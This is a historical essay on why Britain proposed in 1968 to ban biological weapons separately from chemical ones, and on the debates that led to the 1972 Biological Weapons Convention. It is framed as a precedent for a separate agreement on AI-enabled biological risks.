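# Separating biological from chemical weapons negotiations, 1968 to 1971, and the case for a separate agreement on biological risks from AI

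## Biological and chemical weapons control before 1968

Biological weapons cause disease, and chemical weapons poison their victims. Diplomats handled the two together from the 1920s onwards. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons in a separate treaty and leaving chemical weapons, the harder problem, for later talks. The Soviet Union and many other states objected, but the Soviet government dropped its objection in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) followed almost 21 years later. The episode bears on whether governments should first agree on rules to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from helping anyone make biological weapons, and leave the question of how to govern the most capable AI models in general for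 later.

### The weapons

A biological weapon is a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, together with the means of delivering it. A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, such as mustard gas or nerve gas, again with its means of delivery. What separates them is multiplication. Fourteen experts who advised the UN Secretary-General in 1969 defined chemical agents by their direct toxic effects on people, animals and plants, and biological agents by their need to multiply inside the victim. Their findings appear in SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), the fullest account of the early talks, which Jozef Goldblat wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. (Documents of the period often have "bacteriological" where a modern writer would put "biological".)

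Governments had to decide whether to treat toxins as biological or chemical weapons, because toxins share features of both. They are poisons that bacteria, plants or animals make, but they are not alive and cannot reproduce, so they cannot start an epidemic. The 1969 experts counted them as chemicals. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, adds that chemists can also synthesise toxins, which makes the artificial ones even more like chemical weapons.

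The clearest difference between chemical and biological weapons is speed. The most toxic gases act within minutes or even seconds, and blister agents such as mustard act within a few hours. A biological agent has to multiply first, which rarely happens within a day or two and may take weeks.

Biological weapons were also less reliable than chemical weapons. The experts thought their effects might be devastating or negligible, depending on the weather and the agent, and might rebound on the side that used them. Consultants to the World Health Organization warned in November 1969 that an attack meant to kill might achieve little, while one meant only to sicken might kill many people. The effects of chemical weapons also depended on the weather, but they varied less. The consultants estimated that four tons of the nerve gas sarin, dropped efficiently on a city, could kill tens of thousands of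 people in conditions that favored the attacker and thousands in conditions that did not.

The UN experts estimated that biological weapons could affect a far larger area than nuclear or chemical weapons. In a hypothetical attack by a single strategic bomber on an unprotected population, a one-megaton nuclear bomb would affect up to 300 square kilometres and 15 tons of nerve agent up to 60, while 10 tons of a biological agent might affect up to 100,000. The experts based the biological figure on laboratory work, field trials and natural epidemics because they had no evidence from battlefield use.

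American and British delegates concluded that chemical weapons were mainly tactical, for use on the battlefield, and biological weapons mainly strategic. A commander attacked with gas could retaliate with gas and see the result at once. The American delegate could imagine few situations in which a state would try to restore a military balance with a weapon that took days to work. Both governments wanted separate treaties, which gave them a motive to draw this distinction, but the experts' figures on timing support it.

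Chemical weapons had been used in several wars by 1968, while negotiators that year generally worked on the assumption that nobody had yet fought with biological weapons. Both sides used gas on a large scale in the First World War, Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan began using it in China in 1937. In June 1967 the International Committee of the Red Cross confirmed the use of poison gas in Yemen, where Egyptian troops were fighting in a civil war. Egypt denied responsibility. Britain looked for governments willing to raise the matter at the United Nations and found none. The 1969 experts knew of no clear evidence that biological weapons had been used in modern warfare, though historians have since documented Japanese biological attacks in China during the Second World War.

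### The Geneva Protocol

In 1968, the main treaty on biological and chemical weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which came out of a conference on the arms trade. The American delegation had proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. Other delegations objected that this would not stop anyone from using gas and would discriminate against states that made none of their own. The Americans then suggested a separate document with wording from a 1922 treaty against gas warfare, which had never taken effect because France opposed its provisions on submarines. Poland asked to add bacteriological warfare, and nobody objected.

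Parties to the Protocol accepted a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, along with similar liquids, materials and devices, and extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons remained legal, as Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

The promise not to use these weapons was conditional. The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract under which a state owed nothing to an enemy outside the Protocol and could retaliate in kind if another party broke the agreement by attacking it. Many governments, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, stated these conditions in formal reservations when they ratified. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) concludes that the reservations reduced the Protocol to an agreement against first use.

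The reservations gave governments a reason to keep stocks of gas, because a state that reserves the right to retaliate with gas needs some to retaliate with. Negotiators between the wars had faced the same difficulty. SIPRI observes that once most of them accepted reprisals in kind, they also had to allow some production of chemical agents.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it. The President withdrew it from the Senate in 1947, along with other pending treaties, and in 1952 the American government openly called it obsolete. By then Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union had been parties for more than twenty years. American officials in the 1960s said that they respected the Protocol's principles and objectives, a weaker commitment than ratification. According to the U.S. State Department, the Senate had still not approved it when President Nixon's first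 term ended.

### Why governments treated the two weapons as one subject

The Protocol included biological weapons at a time when few people took them seriously. A League of Nations report of 1924 had judged them not particularly formidable, and governments gave up little by banning their use. Later negotiators continued to group biological weapons with chemical ones. The world disarmament conference of 1932 and 1933 considered chemical, bacteriological and incendiary weapons together. In 1948 a UN commission included "lethal chemical and biological weapons" in its definition of weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear ones. In 1954 West Germany pledged not to make chemical or biological weapons, and the American and Soviet plans for general disarmament in the early 1960s covered both.

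By the time SIPRI began its study of biological warfare in 1966, biological and chemical weapons were usually treated together in law, military organisation and the public mind. SIPRI had planned to study biological warfare alone, but it soon widened the project to include chemical weapons because it found that it could not discuss one without the other.

An early exception was a draft article from the 1930s, quoted by Tuzmukhamedov, in which states would have given up gas "subject to reciprocity" but bacterial warfare "unreservedly". Some diplomats had therefore accepted a stricter rule for biological weapons more than thirty years before anyone proposed a separate disarmament treaty for them. The conference failed, and the article was never adopted.

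### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In the 1960s American forces in Vietnam used tear gas against enemy fighters and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. Hungary raised this at the UN General Assembly in November 1966, with a draft resolution that would have declared it an international crime to use chemical and bacteriological weapons to destroy people and their means of existence.

The American representative replied that the Protocol concerned deadly gases such as mustard and phosgene. He said that police in more than fifty countries used tear gas on their own citizens, and that it was more humane than rifle fire and grenades when guerrillas hid among villagers. The herbicides, he added, were the same chemicals that farmers used on weeds. Hungary had expected this defence and had argued, when presenting its draft, that riot control and war fell under different bodies of law. Western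 states amended the resolution into a general call to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives", which each side could support without changing its view of Vietnam. The Assembly passed it by 91 votes to none.

The wording of the Protocol did not settle whether it banned tear gas. Britain had maintained since 1930 that the banned "other gases" included tear gas, and France agreed. The American representative dissented in 1930, but in 1932 he said that there was no question of using tear gas in war and that the United States only wished to keep it for its police. The French text of the Protocol added to the uncertainty, since it has "similar" gases where the English has "other" gases.

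By December 1969 the American position had few open supporters. That month the General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare that international law already prohibited all chemical and biological warfare, including the use of chemicals against plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. Supporters of the resolution argued that nobody could draw a sharp line between harassing gases and more dangerous ones, and that using tear gas in battle might provoke an enemy into using something worse. Most of the abstaining states were American allies, and many of them objected mainly to the Assembly interpreting a treaty by resolution. Two months later Britain announced that the Protocol did not cover CS, the tear gas in use in Vietnam, abandoning an interpretation it had held for forty years.

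The dispute made it harder for the disarmament talks to define chemical weapons. A chemical treaty would have to list what it covered, and any list would imply a judgement on the chemicals American troops were then using in Vietnam. Biological weapons raised no comparable difficulty, since no government was then defending their use in the field.

### The Geneva committee in the summer of 1968

Any new treaty would have to pass through the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which a declassified history of the Johnson years called the principal negotiating forum (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in 1961, and it first met in March 1962. Five members came from the Western alliance (Britain, Canada, France, Italy and the United States) and five from the Soviet bloc (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania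 and the Soviet Union). The other eight were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France never took its seat, and China was not a member. Eight more states joined in the summer of 1969, and the body became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament reported to the UN General Assembly but was not formally a UN organ. Cartagena (2019), in *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament*, traces its design to the major powers' belief that a small body working by consensus could negotiate better than the full Assembly. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the chair and prepared much of the paperwork. A committee record shows the co-chairmen submitting the draft annual report (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, 1964). In March 1968 the American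 side gave the Soviet side a draft of the committee's report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (University of Maryland, *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations*, 1968).

Smaller members still had some leverage. When India, Brazil and Burma complained about the report on that treaty, the drafters removed the disputed passages. According to the minutes of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, they chose not to record who held which view because the committee had not done so in the past. This procedure favoured texts that nobody would openly oppose, and it could not produce a treaty unless both superpowers wanted one.

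Work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken up most of the committee's time, and Sweden's 1967 request for work on chemical and biological weapons had produced no result. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008), and when the committee reconvened on 16 July, it needed a new subject. Two options were a ban on all nuclear tests and a halt to making fissile material for weapons, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency history records problems with each. Chemical and biological warfare went on the provisional agenda as a non-nuclear measure, and many delegations thought it among the most urgent.

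The members disagreed about what to do. The Soviet government wanted every state to comply with the Geneva Protocol, and in the same proposal accused the United States of using chemical weapons in an aggressive war. The American general Earle Wheeler dismissed the proposal as "obviously designed for other than serious negotiations". Sweden wanted the broadest possible reading of the Protocol, and Britain, in a working paper of 6 August, suggested starting with biological weapons alone. When the session closed on 28 August, the members had agreed only to recommend an expert study of both kinds of weapons, which became the UN report of 1969.

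### Timeline, August 1968 to April 1972

The dates follow SIPRI, Tuzmukhamedov and UNODA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1968 | Britain submitted its working paper on biological weapons to the Geneva committee |
| 20 December 1968 | The UN General Assembly asked for an expert report on chemical and biological weapons |
| 1 July 1969 | The UN published the experts' report |
| 10 July 1969 | Britain tabled a draft treaty on biological weapons alone |
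| 19 September 1969 | The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a joint treaty on both weapons |
| 25 November 1969 | President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States |
| 14 February 1970 | The United States extended the renunciation to toxins |
| 25 August 1970 | Twelve non-aligned members of the committee called for dealing with both weapons together |
| End of March 1971 | The Soviet Union and its allies accepted a separate biological treaty |
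| 5 August 1971 | The United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts |
| 28 September 1971 | The committee concluded its negotiation of the text |
| 16 December 1971 | The General Assembly approved the BWC by 110 votes to none, with one abstention |
| 10 April 1972 | The BWC opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington |

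## The British proposal of 1968

On 6 August 1968, Britain gave the Geneva committee a four-page working paper that contained no treaty text. In it the Foreign Office listed what a convention against "microbiological" warfare might include, to brief the lawyers who would later write one. The British representative avoided the word "biological" because a human being could also count as a biological agent. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, tabled a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969.

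### How the idea arose in London

British and American officials seem to have first discussed negotiating on biological and chemical weapons separately in October 1967, when the Foreign Office's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit met its American counterparts. *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018) takes this from *Britain and Disarmament* (2012), a history that Walker, a member of the research unit, wrote from government records. Zanders adds that the British archives do not show how the suggestion became policy.

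The unit had already studied the subject. Its first head was Hedley Bull, an Australian-born political scientist who had argued in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) that arms control should aim at strategic stability more than at disarmament. Bull ran the unit for two years from 1965 and advised the Labour government that biological weapons were not really useful. In a 2008 talk reported by the blog Disarmament Insight, Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, said that this advice began the long internal debate that produced the British proposal. An anonymous commenter on the post, who was versed in the Foreign Office files, disputes her account, attributing the study to the whole unit and finding it difficult to establish a direct link between the study and the proposal.

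British officials had briefly considered building on the Geneva Protocol, but the United States was unlikely to join it while using tear gas in Vietnam. It was also unclear whether the Protocol applied to the gas attacks in Yemen, because Egypt was a party and Yemen was not. A treaty abolishing chemical weapons would have needed intrusive inspection, which the Soviet Union opposed. Zanders suggests that these obstacles may have persuaded British planners that a biological treaty had a better chance, although several senior officials had serious misgivings about a ban without verification.

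The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a loose deadline for the work. On 10 June 1968, three weeks before the treaty opened for signature, R. Hope-Jones of the Foreign Office's Atomic Energy and Disarmament Department sent a colleague a memorandum titled "The Next Steps in Disarmament". According to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, Mulley told the House of Commons on 21 June that chemical and biological weapons were a priority among the non-nuclear subjects. He gave much the same answer on 1 July to Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who wanted a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. By 16 July the British representative in Geneva was suggesting that it might be easier to tackle biological weapons first.

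That month a working party of the Defence and Overseas Policy Committee reviewed a Foreign Office paper that became the basis of the British proposal. An early version gave the World Health Organization the job of investigating alleged attacks. The Minister of Health replied that the organisation's constitution did not allow this. He preferred a panel of UN experts, partly because complaints about Vietnam might otherwise reach the organisation's conferences.

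The Ministry of Defence strongly opposed the initiative, according to a December 1968 letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson from the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968), the name then on SIPRI's letterhead. The writer guessed that the ministry foresaw growing pressure on the United States to clarify its own policy. The commenter on Disarmament Insight connects the ministry's worry with Polaris, Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missile, which Britain hoped to improve with American help. The evidence for this connection is slight, consisting of a single remark by the Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, that makes sense only to a reader who knows the secret papers on Polaris.

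Zanders writes that the US government was "vehemently opposed" to a treaty without verification and warned Britain that it would feel obliged to attack one. As a compromise, Britain agreed to submit a paper for discussion, which the Americans could accept, and the United States eventually agreed to a UN study of chemical weapons. British officials said that public concern at home would still oblige them to present a draft treaty in January 1969, but they did not present one until July.

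The US representative responded coolly in the committee, calling verification a serious problem and proposing that a working group study the British idea if it had wide support. The SIPRI letter offers two interpretations. The Americans might have been stalling until everyone forgot the subject, or they might have wanted the committee to tacitly accept that biological and chemical weapons could be handled separately. In July 1969, a week before Britain submitted its draft, President Nixon told the committee that his delegation would examine any approach offering "the prospect of reliable arms control". His message, reproduced in the committee's annual report (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1969), did not mention the British plan.

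### The case for starting with biological weapons

The argument in the working paper, whose full text SIPRI reprints, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Geneva Protocol had gaps that only a new agreement could fill.
2. Many governments valued chemical weapons. Armies had used them on a large scale, and some states thought they must be ready to use them again.
3. Nobody had established that any state had used biological weapons, and people abhorred them even more than gas.
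4. Strict verification was impossible for both weapons, but governments would insist on it only before giving up chemical ones.
5. Governments could therefore agree on a biological ban sooner.

Britain listed several faults in the Protocol besides the reservations and the dispute over tear gas. The word "bacteriological" did not cover every microbe an army might use. The phrase "in war" might exclude hostilities that were not legally war. Jurists disagreed on whether the Protocol bound states that had never joined it. The British representative also rejected the view that the Protocol had kept Germany from using gas in the Second World War. He thought fear of retaliation was a more likely explanation, because Hitler had shown little concern for the convention on prisoners of war.

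The list of the Protocol's faults annoyed governments that regarded the Protocol as settled law, and the Foreign Office came to regret it. In May 1969 a scientist at the National Institute for Medical Research in London met Hope-Jones, by then the main drafter of the treaty, and reported to Meselson that Hope-Jones agreed the wording had been "a tactical mistake" (National Institute for Medical Research, 1969). The draft Britain tabled in July opened with praise for the Protocol's contribution to "mitigating the horrors of war".

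The premise that biological weapons had little military value was weakly supported. Bull's unit had judged them to be of little use, but in the working paper Britain relied on the absence of proven use, which does not show that they lacked military value. Some advocates of separation also argued, wrongly according to the SIPRI letter, that nobody had yet developed the hardware for biological attack. The United States had biological weapons, which it renounced in November 1969.

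The British minister Lord Shepherd told the House of Lords in July 1969 that there was perhaps a greater need to deal with biological than with chemical agents because of the consequences of biological warfare (Hansard, 1969). Britain later warned the committee that scientific progress might soon transform how states could make and use the weapons. These concerns are compatible with the argument that biological weapons were too erratic for a general to rely on, because an erratic weapon can still kill large numbers of civilians. If research was likely to make the weapons more dependable, governments had a reason to ban them before their armed forces wanted them.

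Separation also helped Britain by postponing the question of tear gas. When Dalyell asked in the Commons on 21 July 1969 why the draft left out harassing agents, Mulley replied that progress would be faster with biological weapons first, and that harassing agents would be among the harder problems when the talks turned to chemicals (Hansard, 1969). Hope-Jones had said privately in May that the Foreign Office was trying not to define its attitude. He supposed that if forced to, it would probably return to Britain's position of the early 1930s. The government abandoned that position in February 1970.

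### The provisions of the 1969 draft

Under Article I of the draft, each party would promise "never in any circumstances" to use biological agents for hostile purposes against people, animals or crops. This removed the right to retaliate in kind, which Britain had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. The draft covered agents that act by "infection or infestation", where the working paper had mentioned only infection. It did not expressly cover toxins, which Britain agreed to add in April 1970 (Hansard 1970). The drafters left out a declaration, proposed in 1968, that biological warfare was a crime against humanity. Zanders concludes that British thinking centred on the laws of war more than on eliminating weapons. The explicit ban on use did not survive the later negotiations.

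**Production and possession.** Article II prohibited making or acquiring biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no independent peaceful justification". It also covered equipment and vectors (carriers such as insects) intended to aid hostile use. Parties would have three months to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The article needed a test of peaceful justification because doctors and vets work with many of the organisms that could be used as weapons. A laboratory could keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but only in amounts that the vaccine work could explain. The draft gave no figures, so parties would have had to argue over particular cases.

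The same article of the 1969 draft banned research "aimed at production" of prohibited agents or equipment. Britain's 1968 proposal had gone much further. It called for civilian health authorities to have access to any research that might arouse suspicion, for the work to be open to international investigation if required, and for researchers to allow as much public scrutiny as national security and commercial secrecy permitted. The 1969 draft omitted these measures, leaving only a rule about the purpose of research, which an outsider would find difficult to judge without access to the laboratory.

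Article III gave a state two ways to complain. If it believed that it had suffered a biological attack, it could submit its evidence directly to the UN Secretary-General and ask for an investigation. If it suspected another party of any other breach, such as secret production or an attack on a third country, it had to go to the Security Council. Every party would promise to cooperate fully with the Secretary-General's investigators. In a resolution that Britain drafted to accompany the treaty, the Council would tell the Secretary-General to investigate claims by victims "without delay", but to investigate other complaints only when the Council asked.

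Mulley attributed the difference to the problem of access. A state that claimed to be a victim would let investigators in, so an inquiry could be quick and automatic. In other cases, investigators would need the help of a government that "might well object". Britain also wanted the Council to declare in advance that it would consider every complaint urgently, which Zanders reads as a safeguard against vetoes. The safeguard was only partial, because the Secretary-General could not investigate alleged production without a request from the Council, and a permanent member could presumably still have vetoed that request.

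Under Article IV, parties affirmed their intention to give or support "appropriate assistance" to any party if the Security Council concluded that it had suffered a biological attack. The idea came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1968 the Council had welcomed promises by nuclear powers to help non-nuclear states attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. Foreign Office lawyers objected to copying this arrangement, because a biological treaty would not divide its members into those with the weapon and those without. The drafters therefore put the commitment in the treaty itself and applied it equally to all parties. Mulley described it as a deterrent, and as a commitment to help the victim rather than to punish the attacker.

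Some governments worried that Article IV might weaken their right to self-defence. On 26 August 1969, Britain revised the draft resolution, adding a paragraph that reaffirmed this right. Zanders suspects that the United States had raised the concern in private. He argues that the addition blurred the article's humanitarian purpose, because "assistance" could now also mean military help.

Article V of the draft committed the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on chemical warfare, a phrase borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those negotiations would cover measures to strengthen the existing constraints on the use of chemical weapons, but the article did not promise to negotiate a ban on making or possessing them. Mulley described the draft more generously in the announcement that Hansard carries for 10 July, calling it a significant step towards eliminating all biological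 and chemical methods of warfare. The wording of Article V would have offered little reassurance to a government that feared the chemical talks would stall.

Other articles preserved all obligations under the Geneva Protocol and let a party withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Most members of the committee did not engage with these details because they objected to separating biological from chemical weapons at all. Hope-Jones had wondered in May whether the Soviet Union might outdo the British plan with a more sweeping one, and in September the Soviet bloc submitted its joint treaty.

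### Verification

Britain had conceded in the working paper that verification, as disarmament negotiators usually understood it, was not possible for either chemical or biological weapons. Anyone could grow the relevant microbes quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or makeshift laboratory. Inspectors would have to visit every laboratory in every country, which no government would accept, and they might still miss something. The British delegation thought it "beyond the wit of man" to devise a fully effective system. In July 1969, an MP asked in the Commons whether the treaty could provide for action before a complaint, and Mulley answered that no inspection beforehand could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons illegally.

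He thought a ban would be better than no agreement at all. Britain warned in its working paper that, without new obligations, the risk and fear of biological warfare would "continue and intensify indefinitely". It also believed that a treaty could satisfy governments that they were not running unacceptable risks, even if it could not give them certainty. A state might hide a stock of germs from inspectors, but if it used them, the victim would have every reason to request an investigation through the complaint procedure. The prospect of exposure, and of other parties helping the victim, would make an attack less attractive.

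In August 1968 Sweden's representative agreed that perfect control was impossible, but outlined a system that governments could build up in stages. They would begin by being open about their laboratories and factories, and would report regularly on stocks, research, staff and plans. An international agency would collect the information and look for gaps. Other states could then challenge anything suspicious, and inspectors might eventually visit sites. Sweden expected these visits to be easier for biological weapons than for chemical ones. The SIPRI letter similarly argued that safeguards "a lot less than perfect" might still be adequate. In August 1969 Japan asked for scientists to study the technical problems of verifying bans on both kinds of weapon. The British arguments are strong against a system that promises certainty, but they do not show that declarations and occasional visits would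 have been useless, and Britain itself had proposed some access to research in 1968.

Later writers have disagreed on whether the British draft included on-site verification. Milton Leitenberg says it did, while Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan say it did not. The draft contained no routine inspections, declarations or standing inspectorate, but it did provide for investigation after a complaint and required all parties to cooperate. Mulley's remarks about access make sense only if he expected investigators to visit the places concerned. Britain therefore offered on-site investigation of alleged attacks, and possibly of alleged production if the Security Council asked for it, but not routine verification of compliance.

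The British draft gave investigations to the Secretary-General, an international official, and the negotiators removed that role before they finished the treaty. This history qualifies a later official account, quoted in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023). According to that account, a document from the treaty's first review conference, everyone had understood "from the very beginning" that verification would rest on national means.

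### British motives

Wright concluded from British and American archives that the proposal served Britain's strategic interests. Britain could give up biological weapons without altering the balance with the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and would rely more on nuclear weapons. She also argued that London and Washington themselves wanted to avoid inspection, to protect secret activities and commercial information. In public they blamed the Warsaw Pact, which they said would never accept inspection.

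The commenter on Disarmament Insight replied that the initiative arose largely from the need for progress on disarmament after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Technical experts at the time believed that nobody could verify a biological ban, and on-site inspection was politically hopeless because the Soviet Union opposed it. In 1963 the Soviet government had withdrawn its support for even three inspections under a nuclear test ban. The commenter also denied any link with nuclear strategy, since Britain had largely settled its nuclear plans well before 1968. The comment stressed that Britain "fought to the end" for the investigation of alleged attacks.

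The reply is more convincing on timing. Hope-Jones's memorandum and Mulley's answers in Parliament show that, in the weeks before the working paper, ministers and officials were looking for a subject to follow the nuclear treaty. Bull had joined the Foreign Office three years earlier, so his views alone cannot explain why Britain acted when it did. Public concern also played a part, since British officials cited it to the Americans as a reason for pressing ahead.

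Wright's strategic argument better explains the choice of weapon. In March 1968 the government told Parliament that it was doing no work on munitions for spreading disease and that its research was purely defensive (Hansard, 1968). Britain was therefore offering to give up something it did not plan to use. Its wish for progress could still have been sincere, because a government seeking an early agreement would naturally begin with the smallest sacrifice.

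The evidence on inspection is more mixed. Some of the research at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, was secret, and Britain shared classified results with allies, as a ministerial answer in Hansard (1968) confirms. The working paper openly made exceptions for national security and commercial secrets, and the 1969 draft dropped access to research altogether. These facts fit Wright's account. But Britain also proposed a duty to cooperate with investigators that would have applied to its own laboratories. This duty was less risky for Britain than for most states, because Britain had a veto in the Security Council and could probably have stopped an inquiry into its own research. Secrecy may well have limited what Britain was willing to offer, but the technical objection to routine inspection did not depend on it. Sweden, which wanted more control, also accepted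 that no system could be perfect.

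## The case for keeping the two weapons together

Most members of the Geneva committee opposed separation because they doubted that a chemical treaty would follow a biological one. SIPRI observes that the number of treaties would hardly have mattered if governments had expected a quick ban on all the weapons, but they did not. Sweden rejected separation as soon as Britain proposed it in August 1968. The Soviet delegate complained at the same session that Britain was reopening questions that governments had settled long ago.

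The superpowers debated the matter two years later at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. On 27 August 1970, the American delegate, James Leonard, addressed the objections one by one (*Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting*, 1970). His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, replied on 2 September (*Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-Third Meeting*, 1970).

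### Delay and the chemical arms race

In September 1969 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and representatives of eight allied governments asked the UN to take up a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. In their letter, in the UN General Assembly's *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1969), they called the matter urgent because a number of countries were still perfecting, producing and stockpiling both. Soviet delegates in Geneva predicted that a ban on biological weapons alone would lead states to build up chemical arsenals and would make chemical warfare more likely. At the UN, France feared that any solution for chemical weapons would be "postponed indefinitely".

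Critics who expected delay had a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Its parties gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and said they would keep negotiating to end underground tests too. In December 1969 the Indian delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that an end to underground testing was nowhere in sight and that the ban had remained "singularly partial" (UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1706th Meeting* (1969)). Leonard cited the same treaty to ask for patience, saying that governments had first discussed a test ban in the early 1950s and had needed years of technical work to agree on even part of one. The precedent gave critics good reason to distrust a promise of further talks, but it did not show that holding out for a complete test ban would have produced one any sooner.

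The prediction of an arms race was less well supported. Leonard replied that the United States had made no lethal chemical weapons in the nine months since President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He also argued that a state giving up biological weapons would have no reason to make more gas, because the two served different military purposes. The American example proves little, because the United States had already stopped making nerve agents in mid-1968, according to SIPRI. But when Leonard asked which countries would produce more, Roshchin did not name one that had replaced biological weapons with chemical ones.

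Roshchin argued instead that worldwide public demand for a ban on both weapons was putting pressure on the governments that wanted to keep gas. In his view, a treaty that banned only biological weapons would strengthen those governments and create an appearance of progress while they avoided the harder decision. This could happen even if no state ever replaced one weapon with the other. Leonard thought a biological treaty would instead encourage the committee in its work on chemical weapons, but neither man had much evidence for his view.

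Leonard weakened his own case by admitting that a reliable treaty on both weapons was not then possible and that nobody knew "whether or when" it would be. Roshchin exaggerated in taking this to mean that chemical weapons would never be banned, but Leonard had offered no date for a chemical treaty and conceded that his government did not know what verification would satisfy it.

### The Geneva Protocol

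The Soviet delegate warned in 1968 that governments might destroy the Geneva Protocol without putting anything better in its place. The Egyptian delegate, Khallaf, explained the danger more carefully a year later, in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1969). The British draft repeated the Protocol's ban on use, but only for biological weapons. Khallaf thought that two agreements covering the same subject in different ways would cause confusion. Governments would also have to decide where biological weapons ended and chemical ones began, which the Protocol had never required. He added that Britain seemed to think a chemical agreement was not far off, in which case he saw no reason to negotiate on them separately.

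Ivor Porter, for Britain, answered at the same meeting that the two weapons were easy to tell apart, since only a biological weapon could multiply. He did not see how stopping work on the biological draft would speed up a chemical one. Britain did concede something on Article V, whose promise of further talks Alva Myrdal of Sweden had wanted to strengthen. Porter's amended text no longer limited the chemical negotiations to constraints on use, so they could also deal with production and possession. Khallaf had already said that even the pledges Myrdal wanted would not change his mind.

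Leonard could not see how separation would harm the Protocol. He argued that if states eliminated either kind of weapon, they would be less likely to use it, which would strengthen the Protocol. Roshchin replied that governments had dealt with both weapons together in the Protocol, in the peace treaties after the Second World War, in the 1954 agreement on Western European defence and in the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. He feared that treating them differently would weaken the legal rule against using either.

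His account of the treaties was accurate, but the fact that they had long dealt with the two weapons together does not explain why a ban on possessing biological weapons would make using gas more acceptable, and the British draft expressly preserved every obligation under the Protocol. The Polish delegate, Natorf, complained more specifically that Britain's change of position on tear gas in February 1970 had undermined its claim to be strengthening the Protocol. He also suspected that the Western powers wanted a biological treaty partly because it would let them keep using some chemicals in war. No saving clause in the draft could have answered this objection, because it was to the sponsors' intentions.

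### Chemical weapons were the ones in use

Poland's deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, argued in Geneva in April 1970 that the British were wrong to put biological weapons first (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Sixty-Fourth Meeting*, 1970). He accepted the American view that biological weapons were too uncontrollable to be of much use in war. But armies were using chemicals in Vietnam, often against people who had no protection and could not retaliate. Winiewicz concluded that the committee should start with chemical weapons and deal at the same time with biological ones, which everybody thought easier. He also found it suspicious that nobody had proposed discussing biological weapons alone until reports of chemical warfare in Vietnam became public.

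Khallaf added in August 1970 that states would go on developing and stockpiling chemical weapons while the committee worked on biological weapons, which nobody was likely to use. The delay, he said, would make a chemical ban harder to reach every day.

Lord Chalfont, the British minister, had already told the committee that he would discuss both weapons together if the majority wished, but that a biological agreement was better than none. Leonard likewise denied ranking the weapons by importance. He considered both urgent, but called biological weapons "a relatively simple disarmament problem", which chemical weapons were not. He thus conceded most of what Winiewicz said about where the harm was being done, but left open whether insisting on a joint treaty would have reduced it. The United States did not accept that tear gas and herbicides were prohibited weapons, so a joint treaty could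 have stopped their use in Vietnam only if the American government had first changed its mind.

The two sides also argued about how alike the weapons were. Supporters of a joint treaty pointed out that the UN classed both as weapons of mass destruction, that armies delivered them by similar means and often gave the same units responsibility for both, and that an attacker could combine them. Leonard replied that nuclear weapons also caused mass destruction and nobody proposed to wait for a treaty abolishing them. He also answered the argument that both weapons attacked living things by noting that bullets did too. Winiewicz, arguing for a joint treaty, asked whether each biological agent would need its own convention, since the agents also differed from one another. These exchanges settled nothing, because similar weapons can still differ in how easily governments will give them up.

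### The Soviet bloc's joint treaty

The draft that Gromyko and his colleagues sent to the General Assembly on 19 September 1969 would have barred each party from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring chemical or biological weapons. Each party would also have had to destroy its existing stocks or divert them to peaceful uses, refrain from helping anyone else acquire such weapons, and pass laws to enforce the ban at home. The parties would consult one another if problems arose. The draft left blank the time allowed for destruction and the number of ratifications needed. Unlike the British, the sponsors did not include a ban on use, which they considered a matter for the Geneva Protocol.

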